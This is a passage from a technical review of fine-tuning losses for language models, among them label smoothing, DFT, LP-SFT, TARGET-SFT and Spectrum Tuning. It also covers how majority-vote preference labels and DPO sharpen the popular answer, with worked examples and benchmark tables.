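These strings are consistent with a model that gives too much probability to arbitrary tokens, but two excerpts can't prove that smoothing caused them. They appear about once per hundred words, much less often than they would if the model had fully fitted its targets. Either the model stopped well short of those targets, or the sampling method removed most of the unlikely tokens.

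In practice, UAL may help because training stops before the model fully fits the target. A lightly trained model can keep some of the probability that pretraining gave to "camel" and "fox", and a target of 0.8 pushes it less strongly towards certainty about "scorpion". Any remaining variety would then come from pretraining and limited fitting. A target that gave the spare probability to plausible alternatives would preserve variety even if the model fit it fully.

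### Uniform smoothing and calibration

Huang and colleagues measured the effect of label smoothing on calibration, which Wang and colleagues did not measure. They used the same smoothing value, 0.1, for every example. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B on three instruction datasets, with and without smoothing, then tested each model on MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC-Easy with five solved examples in the prompt. These are the expected calibration errors (ECE) on MMLU after training on Tulu 3, one of the three datasets.

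| Model | No smoothing | Smoothing of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.096 | 0.028 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.050 | 0.012 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.341 | 0.020 |

ECE fell in all 27 comparisons, while accuracy changed by at most 1.1 percentage points. The HellaSwag results for Gemma and Mistral trained on the Alpaca dataset are identical to three decimal places, which may be a copying error. Leaving them out doesn't change the pattern.

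Huang and colleagues argue that smoothing penalises the average gap between a model's highest logit and all its logits. They prove that the term smoothing adds to the loss stays within log K of that average gap, up to a constant, so reducing the term tends to reduce the gap, and a smaller gap makes the model less confident.

Smoothing probably improves calibration by slowing the growth of confidence during training, before a model reaches its targets. The targets alone don't explain the improvement, because multiple-choice tests usually compare only the probabilities of the answer options and ignore the rest of the vocabulary. A model that exactly matched a smoothed target for a question in its training data would give the recorded answer's letter a probability of about 0.9 and each other letter about 0.000003, so the recorded letter would still have nearly all the probability among the four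 options.

This is good evidence that plain smoothing can reduce overconfidence with little loss of accuracy. It doesn't conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that plain smoothing failed to raise benchmark scores, since a model can become better calibrated without answering more questions correctly. But every question in these tests has one right answer, so the results concern model uncertainty. The tests also didn't require an uncertainty score for any example.

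Smoothing also adds computation to training. With one-hot targets, an efficient program needs only the stored token's logit and one sum, which it can compute in pieces. The smoothed loss adds a term for every logit in the vocabulary. For a batch of 8,192 tokens with Gemma 2 2B's vocabulary of about 256,000, Huang and colleagues measured a peak of 28,000 MB for a standard implementation. Their program computes the extra terms in small blocks and needs 1,164 MB. It took 73 milliseconds, compared with 105 for the standard implementation and 62 for a compiled version that used 16,000 MB. UAL needs the same sums, multiplied by a different v for each example.

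### Small models with large vocabularies

Huang and colleagues trained Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on the same data. Label smoothing clearly improved the calibration of the largest model but helped the two smaller ones much less.

They explain this by the limits on how confident a small model can become. A model computes its logits by multiplying a feature vector of D numbers by a matrix with one column per token. If the entries of the vector and the strength of the matrix stay within fixed limits, the highest logit can exceed the others by at most about R, which grows with the square root of D. The highest probability the model can give a token is then

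1 / (1 + (K − 1) e^(−R))

Suppose R is 12 for a small model. Doubling the length of its feature vectors would raise R to about 17.

| Vocabulary size | Highest probability, R = 12 | Highest probability, R = 17 |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.84 | 0.999 |
| 256,000 | 0.39 | 0.99 |

A small model with a large vocabulary has to leave some probability on many other tokens, so it can't become very overconfident. Label smoothing only penalises high confidence, so it has little to correct in such a model and can't help an underconfident one.

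The explanation depends on R being low in real models. If R were 30, neither vocabulary would noticeably limit confidence. The three Llama models also differ in ways other than feature vector length, so we can't isolate this cause from their results.

Gemma 2 2B is an exception. It is small and has one of the largest vocabularies, yet smoothing reduced its calibration error on MMLU more than that of any other model in the main comparison. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to softcapping, a step in the Gemma 2 models that limits the size of the logits. They argue that softcapping allows small models to become overconfident. But in their own formula, smaller logits make high confidence harder to reach, so the exception still lacks a good explanation.

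### Calibration in other languages

Fine-tuning data is mostly in widely used languages, but people use the resulting models in many others. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether label smoothing on such data also improves calibration in languages the data doesn't contain. The experiments used Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with two multilingual versions of MMLU. GlobalMMLU covers 42 languages with four options per question, and MMLU-ProX covers 29 with up to ten. The table gives average ECE on GlobalMMLU.

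| Model and training data | Base model | No smoothing | Smoothing of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, OpenHermes | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.044 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Tulu 3 | 0.051 | 0.185 | 0.043 |
| Mistral 7B, OpenHermes | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.043 |
| Mistral 7B, Tulu 3 | 0.041 | 0.066 | 0.046 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, OpenHermes | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.032 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu 3 | 0.023 | 0.073 | 0.038 |

Smoothing reduced ECE in all twelve comparisons across the two benchmarks. In Yoruba, which the tuning data did not include, ordinary fine-tuning raised confidence but not accuracy, and smoothing limited that rise without any added Yoruba data.

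The gains were smaller on MMLU-ProX. With OpenHermes, for example, smoothing lowered Llama's ECE only from 0.159 to 0.153. Llama's accuracy rose from 25.9% to 35.0% in the same comparison, far more than in any other, so the two runs may have differed in more than calibration. Mistral's average ECE on MMLU-ProX fell from 0.150 in the base model to 0.132 with OpenHermes and 0.129 with Tulu 3, even without smoothing. This does not fit the paper's claim that instruction tuning worsens calibration across all languages.

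Huang, Lu and colleagues warn that large amounts of smoothing can reduce accuracy, and they suggest choosing the amount carefully, either as a fixed value or adaptively. *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, by Huang, Sharma and Mao, proposes choosing it based on confidence in preference training. UAL adapts the amount in SFT, but it applies the least smoothing to tasks with one right answer, where both calibration studies found their gains. With the invented scores above, an arithmetic sum would get 0.025, a quarter of the amount those studies used. UAL may therefore leave uncorrected much of the overconfidence that Wang, Shi and colleagues traced to questions the model could already answer.

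## Other ways to reshape the training target

Label smoothing gives nearly all of its spare probability to tokens that make no sense as an answer. Other methods give it to more plausible tokens, or weaken the pull towards the stored token only at some positions. Xie and colleagues describe most of these methods with one formula for the target at each position:

Q = g × (observed token) + (1 − g) × (alternatives)

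The observed token is the one stored in the dataset. The number g, between 0 and 1, is how far the developer trusts that token. The remaining weight, 1 − g, goes to the alternatives, which are a probability distribution over tokens. Standard SFT sets g to 1. Label smoothing, including UAL, sets g to 1 − v and spreads the remaining v evenly over the vocabulary.

Suppose again that a model asked for a desert animal gives camel 0.5, scorpion 0.3 and fox 0.2, and the stored answer is scorpion. A second model that guides the training, called the teacher, gives 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 in the same order. With g = 0.8, the choice of alternatives changes the target as follows.

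| Alternatives | Camel | Scorpion | Fox | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| The model's own distribution | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| The teacher's distribution | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Since the cross-entropy gradient is p_k − Q_k, subtracting any loss's gradient from p_k gives the target that the loss implies. If a developer multiplies a token's loss by a weight w between 0 and 1, the implied target is w × (stored token) + (1 − w) × (the model's current prediction). The second term matches what the model already predicts, so it has no effect. Reducing a token's weight therefore makes the model change less, but doesn't train it toward any other answer.

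### Weighting tokens by the model's own confidence

*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which multiplies each token's loss by the probability p that the model currently gives the token. The training program treats this weight as a constant when it computes the gradient, so the change takes one line of code.

The idea comes from rewriting SFT as reinforcement learning, in which the model samples its own responses and gets a reward of 1 only when it reproduces the stored one exactly. To match the SFT gradient, this reward must be multiplied by 1/p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the response. The reward for a response with a probability of 0.01 is therefore multiplied by 100. Wu and colleagues blame this weight for unstable training and poor generalisation, and they cancel it by multiplying by p. They apply the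 correction token by token because the probability of a whole response is too small to handle reliably.

| Probability of the stored token | Size of gradient on its logit, SFT | Size of gradient on its logit, DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |

DFT gives almost no weight to the unlikely tokens that cause the largest updates in standard SFT. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 100,000 worked mathematics solutions and averaged each model's accuracy over five benchmarks. SFT raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy from 15.92% to 18.01%, and DFT raised it to 31.58%. On Olympiad Bench, a set of competition problems, SFT lowered the same model's accuracy from 15.88% to 12.63%, while DFT raised it to 27.08%.

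DFT gives up the property that lets SFT learn proportions. Take the earlier set of breakup prompts, where 70% of the stored responses are lists, and let p be the model's probability of a list. Under SFT, the average gradient on the list logit reaches zero when p is 0.7. Under DFT it is

0.7 × p(p − 1) + 0.3 × p(1 − p) = −0.4 × p(1 − p)

This is negative for every p between 0 and 1, so training keeps raising the probability of a list until the model stops writing paragraphs. DFT learns the most common answer, which works for arithmetic but not for requests for advice.

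Measurements from mathematics show the same narrowing. *LP-SFT* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models on UltraFeedback, a general instruction dataset, and then examined alternative tokens that the pretrained model had given a probability of at least 5%. Standard SFT pushed 3.7% to 13.3% of these tokens below a probability of 0.1%, depending on the model, while DFT pushed about 70% of them below that level.

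*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (EAFT) uses the entropy of the model's prediction, scaled to between 0 and 1, as the weight. If four animals each have a probability of 0.25, the weight is 1. If one answer has 0.97 and three others have 0.01 each, the weight is about 0.12. The model therefore learns little when it is sure of one token and the dataset contains another, which EAFT's developers call a confident conflict. This limits the damage a wrong label can do to a model that knows 48 plus 36, but it also makes a confident misconception harder to correct. For the village railway station, the model spreads its probability over many years, so EAFT trains at nearly full strength, while DFT does not.

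*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct after training on mathematics. The mathematics average rose from 68.3 to 69.4 with SFT and 69.3 with EAFT, but fell to 63.5 with DFT. EAFT's benefit here was less forgetting. The average on general tests fell from 81.1 to 80.1 with EAFT, 78.1 with DFT and 76.5 with SFT.

### Raising entropy only where alternatives are plausible

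A simpler remedy is to reward the model for high entropy at every position. This has the same flaw as label smoothing, because it pushes the model towards an even spread of probability over the vocabulary. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) shows nonsense tokens in text from a model trained this way. In *Learning While Staying Curious*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that a small entropy reward barely changed the model and a large one destabilised training. An intermediate reward raised entropy without reliably improving accuracy.

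Their own method, CurioSFT, takes its alternatives from a slowly updated copy of the model. At each position, training proceeds in four steps:

- compute the entropy of the copy's prediction;
- choose an increase of up to 0.5 nats (units of entropy with natural logarithms), larger where the entropy is already high;
- find a temperature, between 1.1 and 1.5, that produces roughly this increase;
- add a penalty to the SFT loss for differing from the copy's prediction at that temperature.

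With the paper's settings, the planned increase is 0.05 for a position with an entropy of 0.1 nats and 0.42 for one with 2 nats. Raising the temperature flattens a distribution but keeps its order. At a temperature of 1.5, the probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for camel, scorpion and fox become about 0.44, 0.32 and 0.24, and all three words remain far more likely than punctuation. When the team used a temperature of 1.3 everywhere, average accuracy fell from 51.0% to 49.8% on mathematics and from 54.2% to 52.2% on other tests.

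SED-SFT, from Chen and colleagues, adds a penalty of (p − 0.5)², where p is the probability of the stored token, at positions where the model's two or three most probable tokens have a low combined probability. In the best-performing setting, these are the 30% of positions with the least concentrated predictions. At the strength Chen and colleagues use, the penalty only slows the rise in p, although they describe it as pushing p towards 0.5. At p = 0.9, it reduces the size of the gradient from 0.1 to 0.028, but the gradient still favours raising p. The penalty also doesn't specify which alternatives should receive the remaining probability.

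*Preserving Diversity* proposes GEM, which weakens the push towards the stored token once that token is ahead. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, prove that its gradient is the same as the SFT gradient computed on a sharpened version of the model's prediction. If sharpening squares the probabilities and rescales them, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.988 and 0.012, so the push at 0.9 falls from 0.1 to 0.012. On the breakup prompts, this version of GEM would settle at 60% lists instead of 70%, which keeps both forms but splits them more evenly than the data does.

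CurioSFT and SED-SFT encourage variety mainly to help later reinforcement learning, which can reward only the solutions that a model samples. Both papers therefore report mathematics accuracy after SFT and again after reinforcement learning. They use different training data and benchmarks, and one starts from Qwen2.5-Math-7B while the other starts from its instruction-tuned version.

| Loss | Chen and colleagues, after SFT | After reinforcement learning | Wang, Gu and colleagues, after SFT | After reinforcement learning |
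|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 43.3 | 56.0 | 48.5 | 53.7 |
| DFT | 54.2 | 55.4 | 48.4 | 54.4 |
| GEM | 40.9 | 55.5 | 49.3 | 56.2 |
| SED-SFT | 42.3 | 57.2 | Not tested | Not tested |
| CurioSFT | Not tested | Not tested | 51.0 | 58.7 |

DFT's large lead in the first study disappeared after reinforcement learning, as one would expect if DFT had narrowed the range of solutions. Chen and colleagues also found that solutions from a DFT-trained Llama model overlapped more in wording than those from standard SFT, and SED-SFT's overlapped least. But GEM ranked below standard SFT in one study and above it in the other. Each new method came first in the study that introduced it, so the rankings need independent confirmation.

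### Preserving the base model's ranking of alternatives

LP-SFT, by Wang, Bi and colleagues, lets the stored token gain as much probability as it would under standard SFT and protects only the proportions among the other candidates. It takes the pretrained model's ten most probable tokens at a position, removes the stored token if it is among them, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. It does the same for the model in training and adds the divergence between the two distributions to the SFT loss.

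In the desert animal example, the pretrained model's probabilities for camel and fox are in a ratio of five to two. Scorpion can rise to 0.93 without penalty if camel falls to 0.05 and fox to 0.02. If fox falls faster than camel, the added term corrects the ratio. If the stored token weren't removed, the added term would hold it near its old probability and oppose the SFT loss. The pretrained model's candidates don't change, so a developer can compute them once and store them.

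The table shows results for Qwen3-14B on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, after training on UltraFeedback. The last column averages nine scores from mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

| Loss | Correct on one attempt | Correct at least once in 16 | Average of nine scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 69.5 | 89.4 | 66.8 |
| Standard SFT | 45.2 | 81.0 | 57.3 |
| DFT | 40.3 | 59.8 | 50.8 |
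| EAFT | 43.0 | 81.0 | 56.9 |
| GEM | 43.0 | 83.6 | 57.5 |
| LP-SFT | 54.7 | 87.6 | 63.5 |

Every training loss made the model worse at mathematics, so the comparison mostly shows how much ability each one preserved. LP-SFT preserved the most, and only 0.8% to 1.8% of the pretrained models' plausible alternatives fell below 0.1% probability. Its benefit was smaller for Llama-3.1-8B, where standard SFT scored higher on all four mathematics measures and LP-SFT's overall average was only 0.7 points above that of standard SFT.

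LP-SFT limits how much probability the alternatives lose only while training is incomplete. The full objective is still lowest when the stored token has a probability of 1. As the model approaches that point, "camel" and "fox" stay in the right proportion, but their probabilities fall to zero.

The base model's alternatives also aren't always good answers. In one of the paper's examples, a model predicting the next word of an algebra solution splits its probability equally between "divide", "let" and "we", any of which could work. In another, it splits its probability almost equally between five digits in the page number of a journal citation. A real citation has only one correct page number, so LP-SFT preserves the model's uncertainty about which digit is correct.

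### Using a teacher for the remainder

Xie and colleagues designed TARGET-SFT to handle tokens that are improbable because the model lacks knowledge. Like DFT, it sets g to the model's own probability p for the stored token. It then draws the alternatives from a mixture of the model and a teacher:

alternatives ∝ (model's probability)^(1−η) × (teacher's probability)^η

With η = 0 the model supervises itself, which is DFT. With η = 1 the teacher supplies all the alternatives. The teacher is usually the released instruction-tuned version of the same model.

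Suppose the stored opening year for the village railway station is 1874 and the model gives it a probability of 0.01. DFT implies a target of about 0.02, so the model learns almost nothing. If a teacher gives 1874 a probability of 0.6 and η is 1, the target rises to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.6, or about 0.60. If the stored token is instead an unusual first word in a solution, and the model and teacher both give it 0.01, the target stays at about 0.02 and the model can keep its usual opening. The teacher's probabilities can help distinguish missing knowledge from optional wording, but only where the teacher has the knowledge that the model lacks.

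Xie and colleagues compared the methods on ten model-dataset pairs, six with mathematics questions and four with medical questions. They trained each model for one epoch and averaged accuracy over 16 attempts per question. The distillation method in the table mixes the stored token with the teacher's distribution at a fixed ratio.

| Model and training data | Base model | SFT | Weighting by own probability | Distillation | TARGET-SFT |
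|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, NuminaMath | 14.92 | 16.72 | 32.94 | 30.83 | 38.05 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, NuminaMath | 15.76 | 23.88 | 37.33 | 25.76 | 39.49 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OpenR1 | 15.76 | 40.55 | 32.20 | 47.36 | 49.50 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, medical | 20.92 | 32.99 | 36.47 | 33.90 | 37.69 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, medical | 22.55 | 47.41 | 38.60 | 41.86 | 47.73 |

TARGET-SFT had the highest average in all ten combinations, though its lead over standard SFT for LLaMA-3.1-8B was only 0.32 points. Its lead over SFT for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on OpenR1 isn't a fair measure, because the team sampled less randomly from the two teacher-based versions than from the others. TARGET-SFT also benefits from an extensively trained teacher, which standard SFT and DFT don't use. The comparison with distillation shows that how a developer uses the teacher matters too. Setting g to a constant 0.5 instead of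 p lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average on OpenR1 from 41.24 to 39.10.

Weighting the loss by the model's own probability helped in mathematics but hurt in medicine, which is the most important result for a developer choosing a loss. It nearly doubled the SFT score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on NuminaMath, from 16.72 to 32.94, but lowered LLaMA-3.1-8B's score on medical questions by almost nine points. A model specialised in mathematics can already write a solution in many ways, so a target token with low probability may be one wording among several, and little is lost by ignoring it. A general model may give the name of a drug a low probability because it never learned which drug is right. If training ignores that token, the model does not learn the right answer from that example.

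Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, found across 8 models and 27 benchmarks that losses that reduce the weight of improbable tokens consistently beat log loss where the model was already strong, while log loss won where the model was weak. Where the model was between these extremes, no loss was best throughout. One of the losses they tested is −p, which has the same gradient as DFT.

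The explanation is plausible but incomplete. LLaMA-3.2-3B also started with a low medical score, yet it gained 3.5 points from weighting by its own probability. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 13 points from the same weighting on NuminaMath but lost 8 on OpenR1, although both datasets contain mathematics solutions, so the stored responses must matter as well as the model. These comparisons don't test the explanation directly, because none of them labelled individual tokens as optional or unknown.

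### Evidence from open-ended prompts

Most of the tests above use mathematics or medical questions with one right answer. A higher score shows that a model has learned better ways to reach that answer or has kept more of what it knew. Counting a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts is correct rewards variety only because one of the attempts might be correct. A higher score on these tests doesn't show that a model offers more kinds of breakup advice.

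Klypa and Cherednichenko ran one of the few direct tests of altered losses on open-ended requests. They fine-tuned models on general instructions, then tested them on story openings, short writing tasks and NoveltyBench, a set of prompts chosen to invite varied responses. They found that standard SFT reduced variety and that their own loss, TOFU, increased it while keeping quality high.

TOFU combines GEM with focal loss, which multiplies the log loss by (1 − p)^γ and so gives more weight to tokens the model predicts poorly. With γ = 2, the multiplier is 0.01 at p = 0.9 and 0.81 at p = 0.1. DFT instead gives more weight to tokens the model predicts well. Klypa and Cherednichenko want to stop a model from ignoring rare patterns, such as the 30% of breakup responses written as paragraphs, while Wu and colleagues want to stop it from memorising unusual tokens. A developer training on both advice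 and mathematics may need both corrections, for different examples. Focal loss isn't a proper scoring rule either, so it can't be relied on to reproduce the 70/30 split.

### Several real answers to one task

Altering the loss can redistribute probability only among answers that are already plausible under the model or its teacher. A developer can instead teach variety with standard SFT by putting several real answers to the same task in the training data. If a request for a cat name is paired equally often with ten different names, a model can't reach zero loss by memorising one of them. As with the breakup prompts, it minimises the loss by learning the proportions, here 0.1 for each name.

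*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea on a large scale, using more than 90 tasks built from more than 40 data sources. Some tasks record how individual people answered surveys or rated chatbots. Others contain interchangeable texts, such as poems in a given format, random draws from a known distribution, or questions that require reasoning under uncertainty. The collection has about 50,100 sequences, of which 38,800 were used for training.

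Each sequence starts with a task description, followed by several outputs in random order. If an output needs context, such as the survey question it answers, that context comes just before it. The model reads the whole sequence, but the loss covers only the outputs. In a shortened, invented example, the description might be "Names that people gave their cats" and the outputs "Miso", "Biscuit" and "Captain".

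When the model predicts the first name, it has only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over the names that people choose. By the third, it can also infer from the earlier names, for instance, that this group likes food names. In a random 20% of sequences, the team removes the description and excludes the first output from the loss, since nothing indicates what it should be. Training lasts one epoch, which limits memorisation.

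The team applied the method to pretrained versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on tasks from sources outside the training data. It measured coverage by counting the distinct valid answers in 100 attempts on 22 tasks, which have many valid answers that a program can check. It measured how well a model matches a target distribution by calculating the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's probabilities and known proportions, such as the share of people who chose each survey answer. A divergence of 0 is a perfect match. The table shows averages over the three models.

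| Measure | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct valid answers, given a description | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Distinct valid answers, given three examples | 37.2 | 21.5 | 42.1 |
| Distinct valid answers, given both | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |
| Divergence from the target distribution | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 |

Given only a description, pretrained models produced valid answers less than 20% of the time. The instruction-tuned models were valid more than 70% of the time, but only about 5% of the valid answers from Gemma and Qwen were distinct. Spectrum-tuned models were valid more than 60% of the time, and about half of their valid answers were distinct. The advantage remained at the other sampling temperatures the team tried.

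The results for steerability are more modest. Here a model sees several examples, such as one person's survey answers, and has to predict the next. Ordinary instruction tuning lowered accuracy significantly in 35 of 76 comparisons with pretrained models and raised it in 7. Spectrum Tuning had little effect on accuracy, which matched the pretrained model's in 10 of 15 comparisons, rose in 3 and fell in 2. It lowered the log loss in 14 of the 15. The difference between accuracy and loss is clear for Gemma on the World Values Survey:

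| Gemma 3 12B | Accuracy | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 42.1% | 1.50 | 0.015 |
| Instruction-tuned | 40.4% | 4.10 | 0.223 |
| Spectrum-tuned | 42.6% | 1.36 | 0.006 |

All three versions guessed about equally well, but the instruction-tuned one was far too confident in its guesses.

Open-ended chat is harder to test because no program can check the answers. Sorensen and colleagues asked four people to judge each response from the Gemma models and counted it as valid if at least three accepted it. On 100 NoveltyBench prompts, the Spectrum-tuned model gave more distinct valid responses than the other two versions. On another 100 chat prompts, it did no better than the pretrained model, partly because it often ignored instructions such as "in five words". Spectrum-tuned models also do worse than instruction-tuned ones on general capability tests, scoring about the same as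 their pretrained versions, so they aren't replacements for a chat assistant.

Further experiments suggest that the answers matter more than how they are arranged in training sequences. When the team kept the same sequences but applied the loss only to the first output, models given a description produced 37.9 distinct valid answers, about the same as before, and matched target distributions equally well. For models given three examples and no description, this change lowered the count from 42.1 to 33.0. Training on several answers in one sequence therefore seems to help a model learn from examples in the prompt. A developer who only wants coverage may be able to store the answers as separate training examples.

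The choice of tasks made a larger difference. Training on 3,900 sequences focused on tasks that test knowledge and skill yielded only 12.7 distinct valid answers from a description, compared with 21.8 for the same number of sequences from the Spectrum collection.

### What answers cost and what a new loss costs

A new loss can be applied to an existing dataset with little extra computation. In Wang, Gu and colleagues' measurements, a training step took 43.2 seconds with standard SFT, 43.7 with DFT, 44.5 with GEM and 53.9 with CurioSFT. LP-SFT needs one extra pass over the data with the pretrained model. TARGET-SFT needs a similar pass with the teacher, and Xie and colleagues saved only the teacher's 64 most probable tokens at each position to limit storage. Tuning and testing add more work than the loss itself, since a loss that helps one model can harm another.

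Collecting answers costs more and takes longer. Ten answers to each of 10,000 open-ended requests would require people to write and check 100,000 responses. Sorensen and colleagues avoided most of this work by reusing existing surveys and datasets, but many ordinary requests have no such source. Sampling answers from an instruction-tuned model is cheaper, but those answers can lack the needed variety. Given only a description, the Gemma and Qwen versions in their tests produced five or six distinct valid answers in 100 attempts.

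Collecting extra answers doesn't have to increase training time. A developer with enough compute to train on 50,000 responses of similar length could use 50,000 requests with one answer each or 5,000 requests with ten. The second dataset shows more of the variety in answers to each request but covers fewer kinds of request. None of these teams compared an altered loss with additional answers using the same amount of training. A developer could reduce the number of answers needed by collecting several only for requests that people have confirmed are open-ended, and keeping one checked answer for each arithmetic problem.

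## Preference labels: what is lost when votes become a winner

Preference training can remove variety that a better SFT target preserved. Suppose ten people compare two answers to the breakup question, a list (A) and a paragraph (B), and six prefer the list. Under the usual majority rule, the dataset records "A wins" and omits the four votes for B.

### What a reward model learns from ten votes

Developers usually turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the probability that one option beats another. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as

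P(A beats B | x) = exp(r(x, A)) / (exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B)))

where x is the prompt and r(x, A) is the reward for response A. Only the reward gap d = r(x, A) − r(x, B) matters, because the formula simplifies to σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). A gap of 0 gives A a 50% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%.

For a pair recorded as "A wins", the reward model's loss is −log σ(d). This loss keeps falling as d grows, so the best gap is unbounded. If the dataset records a soft label of 0.6 instead, the loss is

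−0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log σ(−d)

which is lowest when σ(d) = 0.6, at a gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405.

| Reward gap | Predicted share for A | Loss with "A wins" | Loss with a soft label of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.405 | 60% | 0.511 | 0.673 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.127 | 0.927 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 2.007 |

Keeping the ten votes as ten separate examples has the same effect. Their total loss is ten times the soft-label loss, so it is lowest at the same gap of 0.405. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives the general rule that a reward fitting the pooled votes exactly must have a gap equal to the log-odds of the vote share. The Bradley–Terry model can therefore represent a six-to-four split, and the information is lost when the developer reduces the votes to a single winner.

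Larger panels can make this worse. Suppose each person has a 60% chance of preferring the list on any breakup prompt, and the reward model can't tell the prompts apart. With one judge per pair, 60% of the labels favour lists and the model learns a gap of 0.405. With three judges and a majority vote, 65% of the labels favour lists and the gap is 0.61. With ten judges and ties dropped, 79% of the labels favour lists and the gap is 1.34. A larger panel identifies the more popular form more reliably, but its majority labels make that form look more popular than it is.

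### How a small gap becomes near-certain behaviour

The developer then trains the language model on these rewards. The best policy is the one in Dierking and colleagues' formula, which Rafailov and colleagues write as

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π(y | x) is the trained model's probability of response y, π_ref(y | x) is the reference model's (usually the SFT model's), and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. In this version, a larger β means a stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model.

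Solving this equation for the reward gives β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(x). The Z(x) term is the same for both responses, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. DPO puts the result into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the language model on it directly. For a pair recorded as "A wins", the loss is

L(A, B) = −log σ(βh)

h = log [π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)] − log [π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)]

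The quantity h measures how far training has raised A relative to B, and βh acts as the reward gap. A gap of 0.405 therefore multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(0.405/β), which equals (0.6/0.4)^(1/β). The last column of the table assumes that the reference model gives the two responses equal probability.

| β | Odds of A over B multiplied by | A's share of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
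| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98% |

The model reproduces the vote only when β is 1. When β is 0.1, a 55–45 split in favor of A would give A an 88% share. The policy step therefore widens the majority's lead even when the labels preserve the split. Reinforcement learning with a reward model has the same optimum, although either kind of training may stop before reaching it.

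Developers often want this sharpening. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a model should know about a misconception that half of people believe, but shouldn't repeat it in half of its answers. If six of ten judges choose the right sum and four make a mistake, a model that gives the right sum 98% of the time is better than one that gives it 60% of the time. For the breakup question, the same calculation nearly eliminates the form that four people in ten prefer. The loss depends only on the vote share, so it doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

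### Why judges disagree

Zhang and colleagues traced many of the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to length, underspecified prompts and errors. They also attributed much of the disagreement to style in one dataset and to refusals in the other.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | How to lay out a comparison of two kinds of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | A bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
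| Complexity | How technical to be about Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Kind of refusal | How to reject a loaded question about an ethnic group | 20% | 0% |
| Whether to refuse | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Model's capabilities | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |

One disagreement can have several causes, so the shares don't add up to 100%. They are also rough, since three of the researchers reached moderate agreement (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58) when they classified the same 50 examples from each dataset.

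A developer might want the model to reflect a split over format by producing both forms. But a model that reflected a split over pet discipline by refusing 60% of the time and complying 40% of the time would be erratic. Zhang and colleagues note that developers often prefer a consistent policy in such cases, such as refusing if any user thinks the model should. The vote share is still useful because it shows where a policy is needed.

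Zhang and colleagues also tested whether keeping every vote makes reward models less decisive, as the Bradley–Terry calculation predicts. They trained Bradley–Terry models based on Llama 3 8B, using either majority labels or all the annotations. On MultiPref pairs where nobody had rejected the majority's choice, the average predicted chance of the preferred response winning was 0.79 with majority labels and 0.67 with all the annotations. On HelpSteer2, it fell from 0.75 to 0.72.

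But whichever labels the team used, the models' reward gaps were about as large on divided pairs as on agreed ones. The size of the gap was slightly worse than chance at identifying the divided pairs. A reward model can easily fit one known six-to-four vote, but it also has to predict from the text of a new pair that people will split. These models did not learn to do that from the votes, so Zhang and colleagues turned to reward models that also predict a spread.

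### What a vote share leaves out

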